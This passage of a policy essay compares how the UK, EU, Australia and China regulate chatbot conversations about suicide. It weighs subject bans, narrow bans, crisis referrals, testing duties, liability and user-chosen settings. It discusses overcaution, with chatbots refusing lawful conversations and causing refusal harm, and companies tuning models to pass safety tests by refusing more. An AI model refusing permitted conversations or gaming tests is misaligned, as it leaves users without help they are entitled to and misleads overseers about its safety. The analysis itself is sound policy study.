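In April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation of an individual service under the Online Safety Act, into a suicide forum. Its best-known chatbot cases concern other harms. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) deals with sexual deepfakes that people made with Grok, and Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* describes a second inquiry, into the company Novi.

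### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behavior and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children. It applies to companies that supply such systems and organizations that use them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

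A chatbot that exploited a disabled user's isolation to keep them from seeking help might violate this ban. Regulators wouldn't have to prove that the company intended this, because the Act covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. That makes the ban easier to apply to a chatbot than the British crime of encouraging suicide.

But a suicidal crisis isn't one of the vulnerabilities on the list. The Act's definition of disability requires a long-term impairment, so a healthy adult in despair after a divorce may fall outside it. A separate ban on manipulation isn't limited to people with listed vulnerabilities, but it applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, so it might not cover a chatbot that merely agreed with a user's hopelessness.

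Neither ban restricts a prevention leaflet, a novel or an argument for assisted dying unless someone uses it to exploit or manipulate a person. The Act's preamble also states that lawful psychological treatment may continue. The law therefore permits far more conversation than a ban on "self-harm content" would, though a company may find it harder to know in advance which replies are illegal.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, is more likely to address ordinary failures, but it may not apply to chatbots. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and companies that violate it face fines of up to 6% of turnover. Bassini thinks legislators plainly didn't write it for text generated by a language model. He discusses a proposal by another scholar, Botero Arcila, to treat language models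 as search engines because both return information in answer to a query. The comparison works when a user asks for a crisis line's number but is strained when the user wants somebody to listen.

If the Digital Services Act did apply, it could also protect users from overly cautious chatbots. It requires companies to take account of users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their own terms. If a chatbot refused to answer, a European user might be able to complain that the company had ignored those rights, which an American can't do under the First Amendment.

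Italy's data protection authority acted against a companion chatbot under privacy law rather than either of these laws. In 2025 it fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for privacy breaches. It had earlier ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people.

### Australia

Australia has no national bill of rights, but its High Court has inferred a freedom of political communication from the Constitution. The court asks whether a law that burdens this freedom is proportionate. The freedom limits legislatures but doesn't give anyone a personal right to speak. It would cover an argument about an assisted dying bill, but probably not most private conversations about a user's wish to die.

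Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes that its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered in September 2025 and that took effect on March 9, 2026. Chatbot companies must protect under-18s from sexually explicit conversations and from material that promotes suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Where the risk is high, they must use age assurance. Penalties for violations can reach A$49.5 million. Adults can still receive lawful material that the codes keep from children, but they may have to prove their age first.

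Australian criminal law prohibits using the internet to send anyone, including adults, material that counsels or incites suicide or promotes a method, if the sender intends someone to use it for that purpose. The statute expressly protects public debate about suicide and euthanasia, and campaigns to change the law, as long as the speaker has no such intention.

That protection does not cover some medical conversations about assisted dying. In 2023 an Australian federal court ruled that voluntary assisted dying counts as suicide under this law, so doctors risked prosecution for discussing some aspects of it with patients by telephone or video, even in states that had legalized it. Dying patients had to see a doctor in person to hear how it worked, although anyone could read the arguments for it online. A lawmaker who copied the Australian exception for chatbots would need to protect lawful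 medical information as well as debate.

In October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, demanding information about how they protected children from harms such as encouragement of suicide. The notices did not restrict what the companies' chatbots could say.

### China

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work and study tools that don't offer such interaction. Such a study tool could therefore answer a student's questions about *Romeo and Juliet* without being covered by these rules, though China's general rules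 on generative AI would still apply.

China's rules prohibit companion chatbots from producing content that "encourages, glorifies, or implies self-harm or suicide", in Latham & Watkins' translation. The ban covers adults and doesn't require intent. "Implies" is broad enough that it could cover a chatbot playing Juliet in her death scene, and the rules have no express exception for fiction, prevention or debate about assisted dying. The same article prohibits output that violates "socialist core values" or endangers the nation's honor, so companies must filter political output as well as output about suicide. China's constitution includes a right to free speech, but courts can't strike down rules that violate it.

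The rules also require companies to respond to users in danger. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, sets out two stages. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must promptly produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The company must ask users for such a contact when they sign up.

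An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this "a striking and logistically complicated requirement". The final text drops this requirement, so the company may notify an emergency contact while the user is still talking only to the chatbot.

The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, for a violation that harms someone's life or health. That is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service.

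Chinese scholars disagree with American law mainly about how early to intervene, and less about suicide itself. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules with the laws of New York and California. In Xin's account, American law lets adults choose their own relationships with chatbots and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable from the start and tries to build social values into the product. In line with this approach, the final rules prohibit companies from cultivating emotional dependence and require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

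Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the final rules for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people too crudely. The rules give special protection to children and the elderly, but a 35-year-old with severe depression belongs to neither group. Dong and Wang want regulators to consider users' mental condition.

### One conversation under four sets of rules

| | United Kingdom | European Union (AI Act) | Australia | China |
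|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Services under the Online Safety Act; criminal law applies to everyone | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Chatbot companies under the codes; criminal law applies to everyone | Companies offering continuing emotional interaction |
| Content | Intentional encouragement or assistance; more for children | Exploitation or manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Promotion of self-harm to children; intentional incitement to suicide | Anything that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm |
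| Adults included? | Yes, for illegal content | Yes | Under criminal law, not the codes' content limits | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 14 years in prison; 10% of revenue for a service | €35 million or 7% of turnover | A$49.5 million under the codes | 200,000 yuan and closure of the service |
| Prevention, fiction, assisted dying debate | Safe without intent to encourage | Safe unless exploitative or manipulative | Intent requirement; express protection for public debate | No express protection in companion chatbots |

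Suppose an adult tells a companion chatbot that for weeks she has thought about dying. She has no plan, but she wants to discuss her thoughts frankly. The chatbot suggests a crisis line, and she declines.

In the UK, the chatbot can continue the conversation. Discussing the subject is legal, and no statute requires the company to repeat the referral or tell anyone. The same is true under the EU's AI Act, provided that the chatbot doesn't exploit the user's condition or manipulate her. In Australia, she may have to prove that she is an adult, but after that the codes allow the conversation to continue. In all three places, the company's own rules may well be stricter than the law.

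In China, the chatbot would probably have to calm her and encourage her again to seek help. Whether the company must also contact someone depends on how regulators read the rule. City-Yuwa's translation gives "carrying out" self-harm or suicide as an example of a life-threatening situation, which wouldn't include thoughts without a plan. Latham & Watkins' summary refers to suicidal intent, which covers more people but perhaps still not her. A cautious company might contact someone anyway, because the rules punish failing to intervene and set no specific penalty for intervening unnecessarily.

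If she then wrote that she meant to end her life that night, the Chinese company would very likely have to contact the person she had named, even if she objected. That could save her life, but it could also expose her to someone she fears if she named a relative only because the app required a name. The British, European and Australian rules would still let the chatbot keep talking and wouldn't require the company to alert anyone. This respects her refusal but may leave her with nobody except the chatbot.

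Compulsory alerts may also discourage people from disclosing their thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minorities at greater risk of police violence. A European state that copied the Chinese rule would have to defend it under the Convention's right to privacy as well as Article 10. It would have a good case for alerts when death seems imminent, but a much weaker one for alerts about anyone who mentions suicide. It would also have to explain why a voluntary system like OpenAI's would be much less effective.

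## Which limits protect vulnerable users at the least cost to speech?

Three measures together protect vulnerable users while restricting speech the least: a narrow ban on urging a user in crisis to die or helping them do it, one required crisis referral, and regular testing of how chatbots handle everything else. A ban on the whole subject silences far more people and probably protects fewer. Lawsuits can push companies toward such a ban even where no legislature has passed one.

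Five adults who might type the word "suicide" show how the possible limits differ:

- A novelist wants help with a chapter about a character's suicide.
- A bereaved parent wants to talk about a son who died by suicide.
- A researcher is reviewing studies of whether restricting access to a method reduces deaths.
- An adult with passive suicidal ideation often wishes to be dead, has no plan and wants to talk about it.
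- A person writes that they intend to end their life tonight.

### A ban on the whole subject

The simplest rule forbids chatbots from discussing self-harm at all. It would block methods and encouragement, and the company wouldn't have to judge users' intentions. The legislature would make one decision for every user, and a filter would enforce it. Few people openly defend such a ban, but a cautious company could end up with one by reading California's SB 243 broadly.

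The filter would block a lawful conversation for each of the five users and still miss some people in danger. Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested detectors on 1,800 simulated messages, some of which used slang or only hinted at a crisis (*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, 2025). OpenAI's general moderation tool caught 67.5% of the messages about suicide. A filter could therefore block a novelist's chapter for using the word "suicide" and still miss someone who only hints at a plan.

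Refusals can also hurt users. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user, who had begun confiding in ChatGPT after a parent's accidental death, said the first refusals made her feel ashamed. A professional warned that a hopeless person may conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm."

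The survey results were less negative than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated sample refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, even though most of the samples came from complaints. One man who was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help later decided it had been right. But he lived ten minutes from a crisis center, closer than many people do.

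### A ban on encouragement and practical help

A narrower law would forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and from giving practical help to a user who has shown an intention to act. It would target the most dangerous replies without restricting answers to novelists, parents and researchers. Even Barthold, who opposes most regulation of AI speech, is open to letting a state stop a chatbot from trying to persuade a minor to die. The legislature would decide what to forbid, but the company would have to recognize when a user had shown intent.

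The law's main weakness is that users can lie about their intent. A state could fix this by barring chatbots from giving anyone instructions for self-harm, as OpenAI's own rule does. The wider ban is probably worth the added limit on speech, since even the researcher needs death rates for the review, not instructions.

Encouragement is harder to define. Barthold objects that a phrase such as encouraging a minor to "engage in self-harm" is vague enough to make companies block lawful conversations. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, a skilled clinician both validates a patient's pain and gently challenges distorted thoughts. A chatbot that only validates may deepen a user's despair over several weeks without ever urging self-harm. But a law broad enough to punish that could also punish a sympathetic reply to an adult with passive suicidal ideation. A statute would be safer if it covered only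 clear cases, such as urging a user in crisis to act on their thoughts or hide them from people who could help. Testing is a better way to find harm that builds gradually.

### A mandatory crisis referral

A referral requirement takes nothing out of the conversation. The legislature requires chatbots to tell users in danger where to find help, and the company decides what triggers the message. Barthold thinks such a requirement could survive strict scrutiny, but that letting users sue over every violation would make companies add referrals "at odd and annoying moments." A bereaved parent might accept one helpline number but find repeated referrals insulting. Leaving enforcement to a regulator would reduce the pressure on companies to repeat them.

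It isn't clear how often chatbots now fail to refer users to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often didn't direct users to resources. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, every conversation included a referral, but every simulated user had explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts.

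A referral also doesn't guarantee that a user will reach another person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, best friend and therapist but confided them to ChatGPT. It recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. After she died by suicide, her mother, Laura Reiley, chose to campaign for changes in the industry instead of suing. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can establish what would have happened without it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person.

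Some users have reasons not to call 988. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed feared that a call would bring the police to her door, which can happen when crisis line staff judge the danger to be imminent. A referral might work better for her if it explained when a line may contact emergency services and listed an alternative, such as a friend or doctor. Nepal and colleagues want regulators to examine what a chatbot does after a user declines a referral, which a test can measure even though it would be hard to script in a statute.

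### Duties to test and report

A testing law would make companies check how their chatbots respond to self-harm and publish the results. It wouldn't protect users immediately, but it could expose a dangerous model before release or soon afterward. The burden on speech is small as long as the state requires companies to publish only the results. Researchers favor such a law because they lack data. Thayer and Lyons, who disagree about much else, both consider transparency rules easier to defend in court than rules about content.

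Safety benchmarks restrict speech more when a chatbot must pass them. The Blog of the APA's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, including one on encouraging self-harm, and pairs this with a case about political bias. The pairing is apt because whoever sets the passing score decides what the chatbot may say. A legislature that wanted a minimum score could apply it only to giving instructions for self-harm or urging it, and require only that scores be published for everything else.

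Companies may also train their models to do well on the test. If the test counts only dangerous replies, the easiest way to improve the score is to refuse more often. Companies should have to report two error rates, one for dangerous replies to users at risk and one for refusals of harmless requests like the novelist's. The test should include long conversations, since safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

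The choice of test messages can also greatly change the result. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom worked for Verily, tested a filter that Verily had developed. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of harmless messages in Verily's own dataset, but 14.1% in another company's. A regulator who saw only Verily's test would have greatly underestimated how many harmless users the filter would interrupt.

### Liability after harm

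When families sue after a death, a judge and jury decide whether the company should pay. Liability can't help the person who died, but it compensates the family and gives the company a reason to prevent future deaths. It also covers failures that no legislator thought to prohibit.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that courts should hold companies accountable for real-world harms. Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* proposes that a company be liable if its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable, with any free-speech defense the human would have. This standard is appealingly simple, but its effect depends on which human the court compares the chatbot to. A companion chatbot resembles both a therapist and a stranger on a forum, and a therapist owes a patient far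 more care than the stranger owes another member.

Lyons argues in an AEI article that AI speech can be protected without being immune from liability. If a chatbot defames someone or produces a true threat, the First Amendment doesn't bar a lawsuit. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, likewise thinks AI output is probably protected but subject to existing exceptions. Outside those exceptions, Lyons would have courts ask what a claim is really about. A claim about data collection has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but one that depends on the chatbot's message faces strict scrutiny, even if lawyers call it a design defect.

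Lyons's example is *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected protesters who picketed a military funeral with hateful signs. The dead marine's father had sued for emotional distress, a claim that isn't limited to any particular opinion, but his distress came from the protesters' message. Lyons thinks that Megan Garcia's claim was similar, because the alleged harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said," and that she would probably have lost.

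So for families, "not immune" means less than it seems to. But *Snyder* is a weak precedent for protecting what a chatbot says in a private conversation. The Court stressed that the protesters were speaking about public issues in a public place, whereas a chatbot that discourages a user from confiding in a relative is speaking privately about a personal matter. A claim over such a reply would still be based on the content of speech, but a court could uphold it without endangering public debate.

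The main objection to liability is that fear of damages makes companies block discussion of self-harm. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* traces this argument to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. The Supreme Court recognized that a state uses its power when its courts award damages, and that speakers who fear ruinous awards avoid saying anything close to what the law forbids. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive to defend. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* warns that if families win, companies will have to treat every user as if they were "on suicide watch."

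The threat of lawsuits could lead a company to refuse even conversations that save lives. Suppose a company earns ten cents from each of a million conversations a year about suicidal thoughts, $100,000 in all, and expects one of them to lead to a lawsuit costing $5 million. It would save money by refusing all of them, even if they would have prevented 20 deaths, because it earns nothing for preventing deaths.

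Companies' actual response is less clear. OpenAI and Character.AI announced stricter limits for minors in late 2025, while families were suing them. Yet after more than a year of litigation, most of the chatbots in the September 2026 audit kept talking to users who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. The threat of damages hasn't stopped chatbots from discussing self-harm so far, but courts have barely begun to award damages.

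*Sullivan* also offers a compromise. Public officials can still sue for libel, but they must prove that the newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under an equivalent rule for chatbots, a company would be liable if it knew that its model encouraged suicide, or recklessly ignored signs of it, and failed to take reasonable steps. Some families with genuine grievances would lose under that standard, but a company that tested its model properly and fixed the problems it found would have much less reason to turn the novelist away.

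### Settings that users choose and clinicians inform

A chatbot could let adults choose some of their own protections while they are well. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is the best-known example. Similar settings could show users their own safety plan when they are in distress, or stop repeating a helpline number to a bereaved parent who has already seen it. These settings restrict almost no speech because each user decides only for themselves. They shouldn't unlock instructions for self-harm, because anyone could then turn that protection off.

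People with experience of suicidal thoughts have asked for a setting like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside held focus groups with members of her organization's peer support groups, who wanted to name a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. But the setting can't help people who don't know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter had a colleague open a new ChatGPT account, and the app never mentioned Trusted Contact. When the colleague asked about it, the chatbot said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice chat, and that ChatGPT may suggest it when a user types about suicidal thoughts.

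It may be too late to ask users to name someone once they are seriously considering suicide. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people in that state believe they are a burden to others, which makes them less likely to name anyone. Wilcox would offer the feature to every user before an emergency. A company could do that when someone opens an account and let them skip it.

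Clinicians can also improve the default settings for people who never choose their own. One professional told Tang and colleagues that she asks about a plan, access to means and past attempts, and becomes more concerned with each yes. Users in the same study wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. One proposed a "listening mode," in which the chatbot would say less but let the user continue. No trial has shown that this works, but it would be better for adults with passive suicidal ideation than a chatbot that gives them a helpline number and stops responding.

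### The five users under each design

| Design | Novelist | Bereaved parent | Researcher | Adult with passive suicidal ideation | Person with stated intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the subject | Loses the chapter | Can't talk about the son's death | Loses help with the review | Can't talk about it | Gets no method, but no conversation either |
| Ban on encouragement and practical help | Unaffected | Unaffected | Loses only instructions, if the ban covers everyone | Can talk without the chatbot urging self-harm | Gets no method or urging, and can keep talking |
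| Mandatory referral | May see a misplaced number | May see a number, perhaps too often | May see a misplaced number | Gets a number and can keep talking | Gets a number, but may not use it |
| Testing and reporting | Benefits if tests count over-refusal | Same | Same | Benefits if tests cover long conversations | Benefits only if the company fixed the failure in time |
| Liability after harm | May lose help if the company fears suits | Same | Same | May lose the conversation | Safer if suits improve the model; otherwise only the family can benefit |
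| Chosen settings | Little change | Can stop repeated numbers | Little change | Can name a contact in advance | Benefits only if already set up |

The ban on the subject most harms the adult with passive suicidal ideation, whom it is supposed to protect. The narrow ban protects the person with stated intent with almost no harm to the other four, but it only stops the chatbot from making things worse. That person also needs someone to respond, and none of the six designs guarantees that anyone will. A company could come closer by offering to connect the user directly to a counselor. Whether it should ever contact someone against the user's wishes depends partly on how often it would misjudge the danger.

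### What a detector's warning can justify

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 0.15% of whom are at acute risk. Its detector has the illustrative error rates from the earlier ChatGPT example, catching 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At acute risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at acute risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
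| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 people the detector flags are in danger (about 12%), so it flags about 7.4 people by mistake for each person it flags correctly. Responding to every flag therefore does more good than harm only if it helps the average person in danger more than about 7.4 times as much as it harms the average person flagged by mistake.

A gentle question, such as "Are you thinking about ending your life?", is easy to justify. Trials have found no sign that asking does harm, so the 9,985 people flagged by mistake lose only a few seconds. A shut-off isn't justified, because it would take the chatbot away from all 9,985 and might also leave the 1,350 people in danger worse off. A call to the police could save a life, but it would also send officers to thousands of people in no acute danger, some of whom could be hospitalized against their will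 or face violence.

Asking the question can also make it more likely that the users a chatbot flags are in danger. Suppose that 80% of the people in danger answer yes, and 2% of the others do. The chatbot would then get 1,080 yes answers from people in danger and about 200 from others, so about 84% of the yes answers would be correct. That could justify offering a live counselor, or having a trained reviewer consider an alert to a contact the user has chosen. But if users knew that a yes would bring the police, fewer would say yes. If only 30% of the people in danger answered honestly, the chatbot would identify 405 of them instead of 1,080.

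Even a better detector can raise mostly false alarms when few messages come from people in crisis. Verily's filter caught 99.0% of crisis messages and passed 99.2% of harmless ones in the company's own dataset. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 0.5% of messages came from people in crisis, only 38% of the filter's flags would be correct. At the 0.15% rate used here, the figure would be about 16%. With the error rates from the other company's dataset, it would be about 1%. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the filter cannot be used fully autonomously because of false alarms, and that people must review its flags.

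*Beyond Simulations* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. An automated judge flagged 11 of 600 sessions that clinicians had also assessed, and the clinicians confirmed six. The judge missed none of the confirmed cases, though six is too few to give a reliable miss rate. About 1% of the sessions involved a real concern, a much higher proportion than in the example above, which partly explains why a larger share of the flags were right. The study recommends the judge as a first step before clinician review, not as a trigger for automatic action.

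### How a chatbot differs from a human speaker

Because chatbots have so many users, their mistakes and the restrictions on them affect more people. A counselor who gives bad advice endangers their own clients, while a flaw in one model can recur in millions of conversations. That justifies testing a chatbot more thoroughly than anyone would test a friend. But a bad rule for chatbots also affects more people than a bad rule for one counselor, because every user of the model loses the same answer.

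*Private address* strengthens the case for the narrow ban. Thayer points out that a chatbot can encourage a child to fall in love with it or keep secrets from a parent, which a bookstore doesn't do. This difference justifies a rule against pressuring a particular user, but not a rule against giving the researcher facts available in the bookstore's books.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations complicates any rule that depends on what a user has disclosed. A friend who heard about suicidal thoughts last week would listen differently today, and OpenAI built its safety summaries so that ChatGPT could also take earlier disclosures into account. But if the narrow ban applies to anyone who has ever shown intent, a novelist who survived a crisis five years ago might get more guarded answers for life. Any record of past intent should therefore expire, and the user should be able to see and correct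 it.

The most important difference may be how easily a chatbot can be changed. No state could retrain every counselor overnight, but OpenAI reported that one update in October 2025 reduced replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. A company that can correct a model so quickly has little excuse for leaving a known danger in place, which is a strong reason to require testing. But this also makes censorship easier. Barthold compares a chatbot under government control to a Soviet library that officials can rewrite "quickly, silently, and at scale." A state that can order a change to every conversation should have to do so through a published rule that users can challenge in court.
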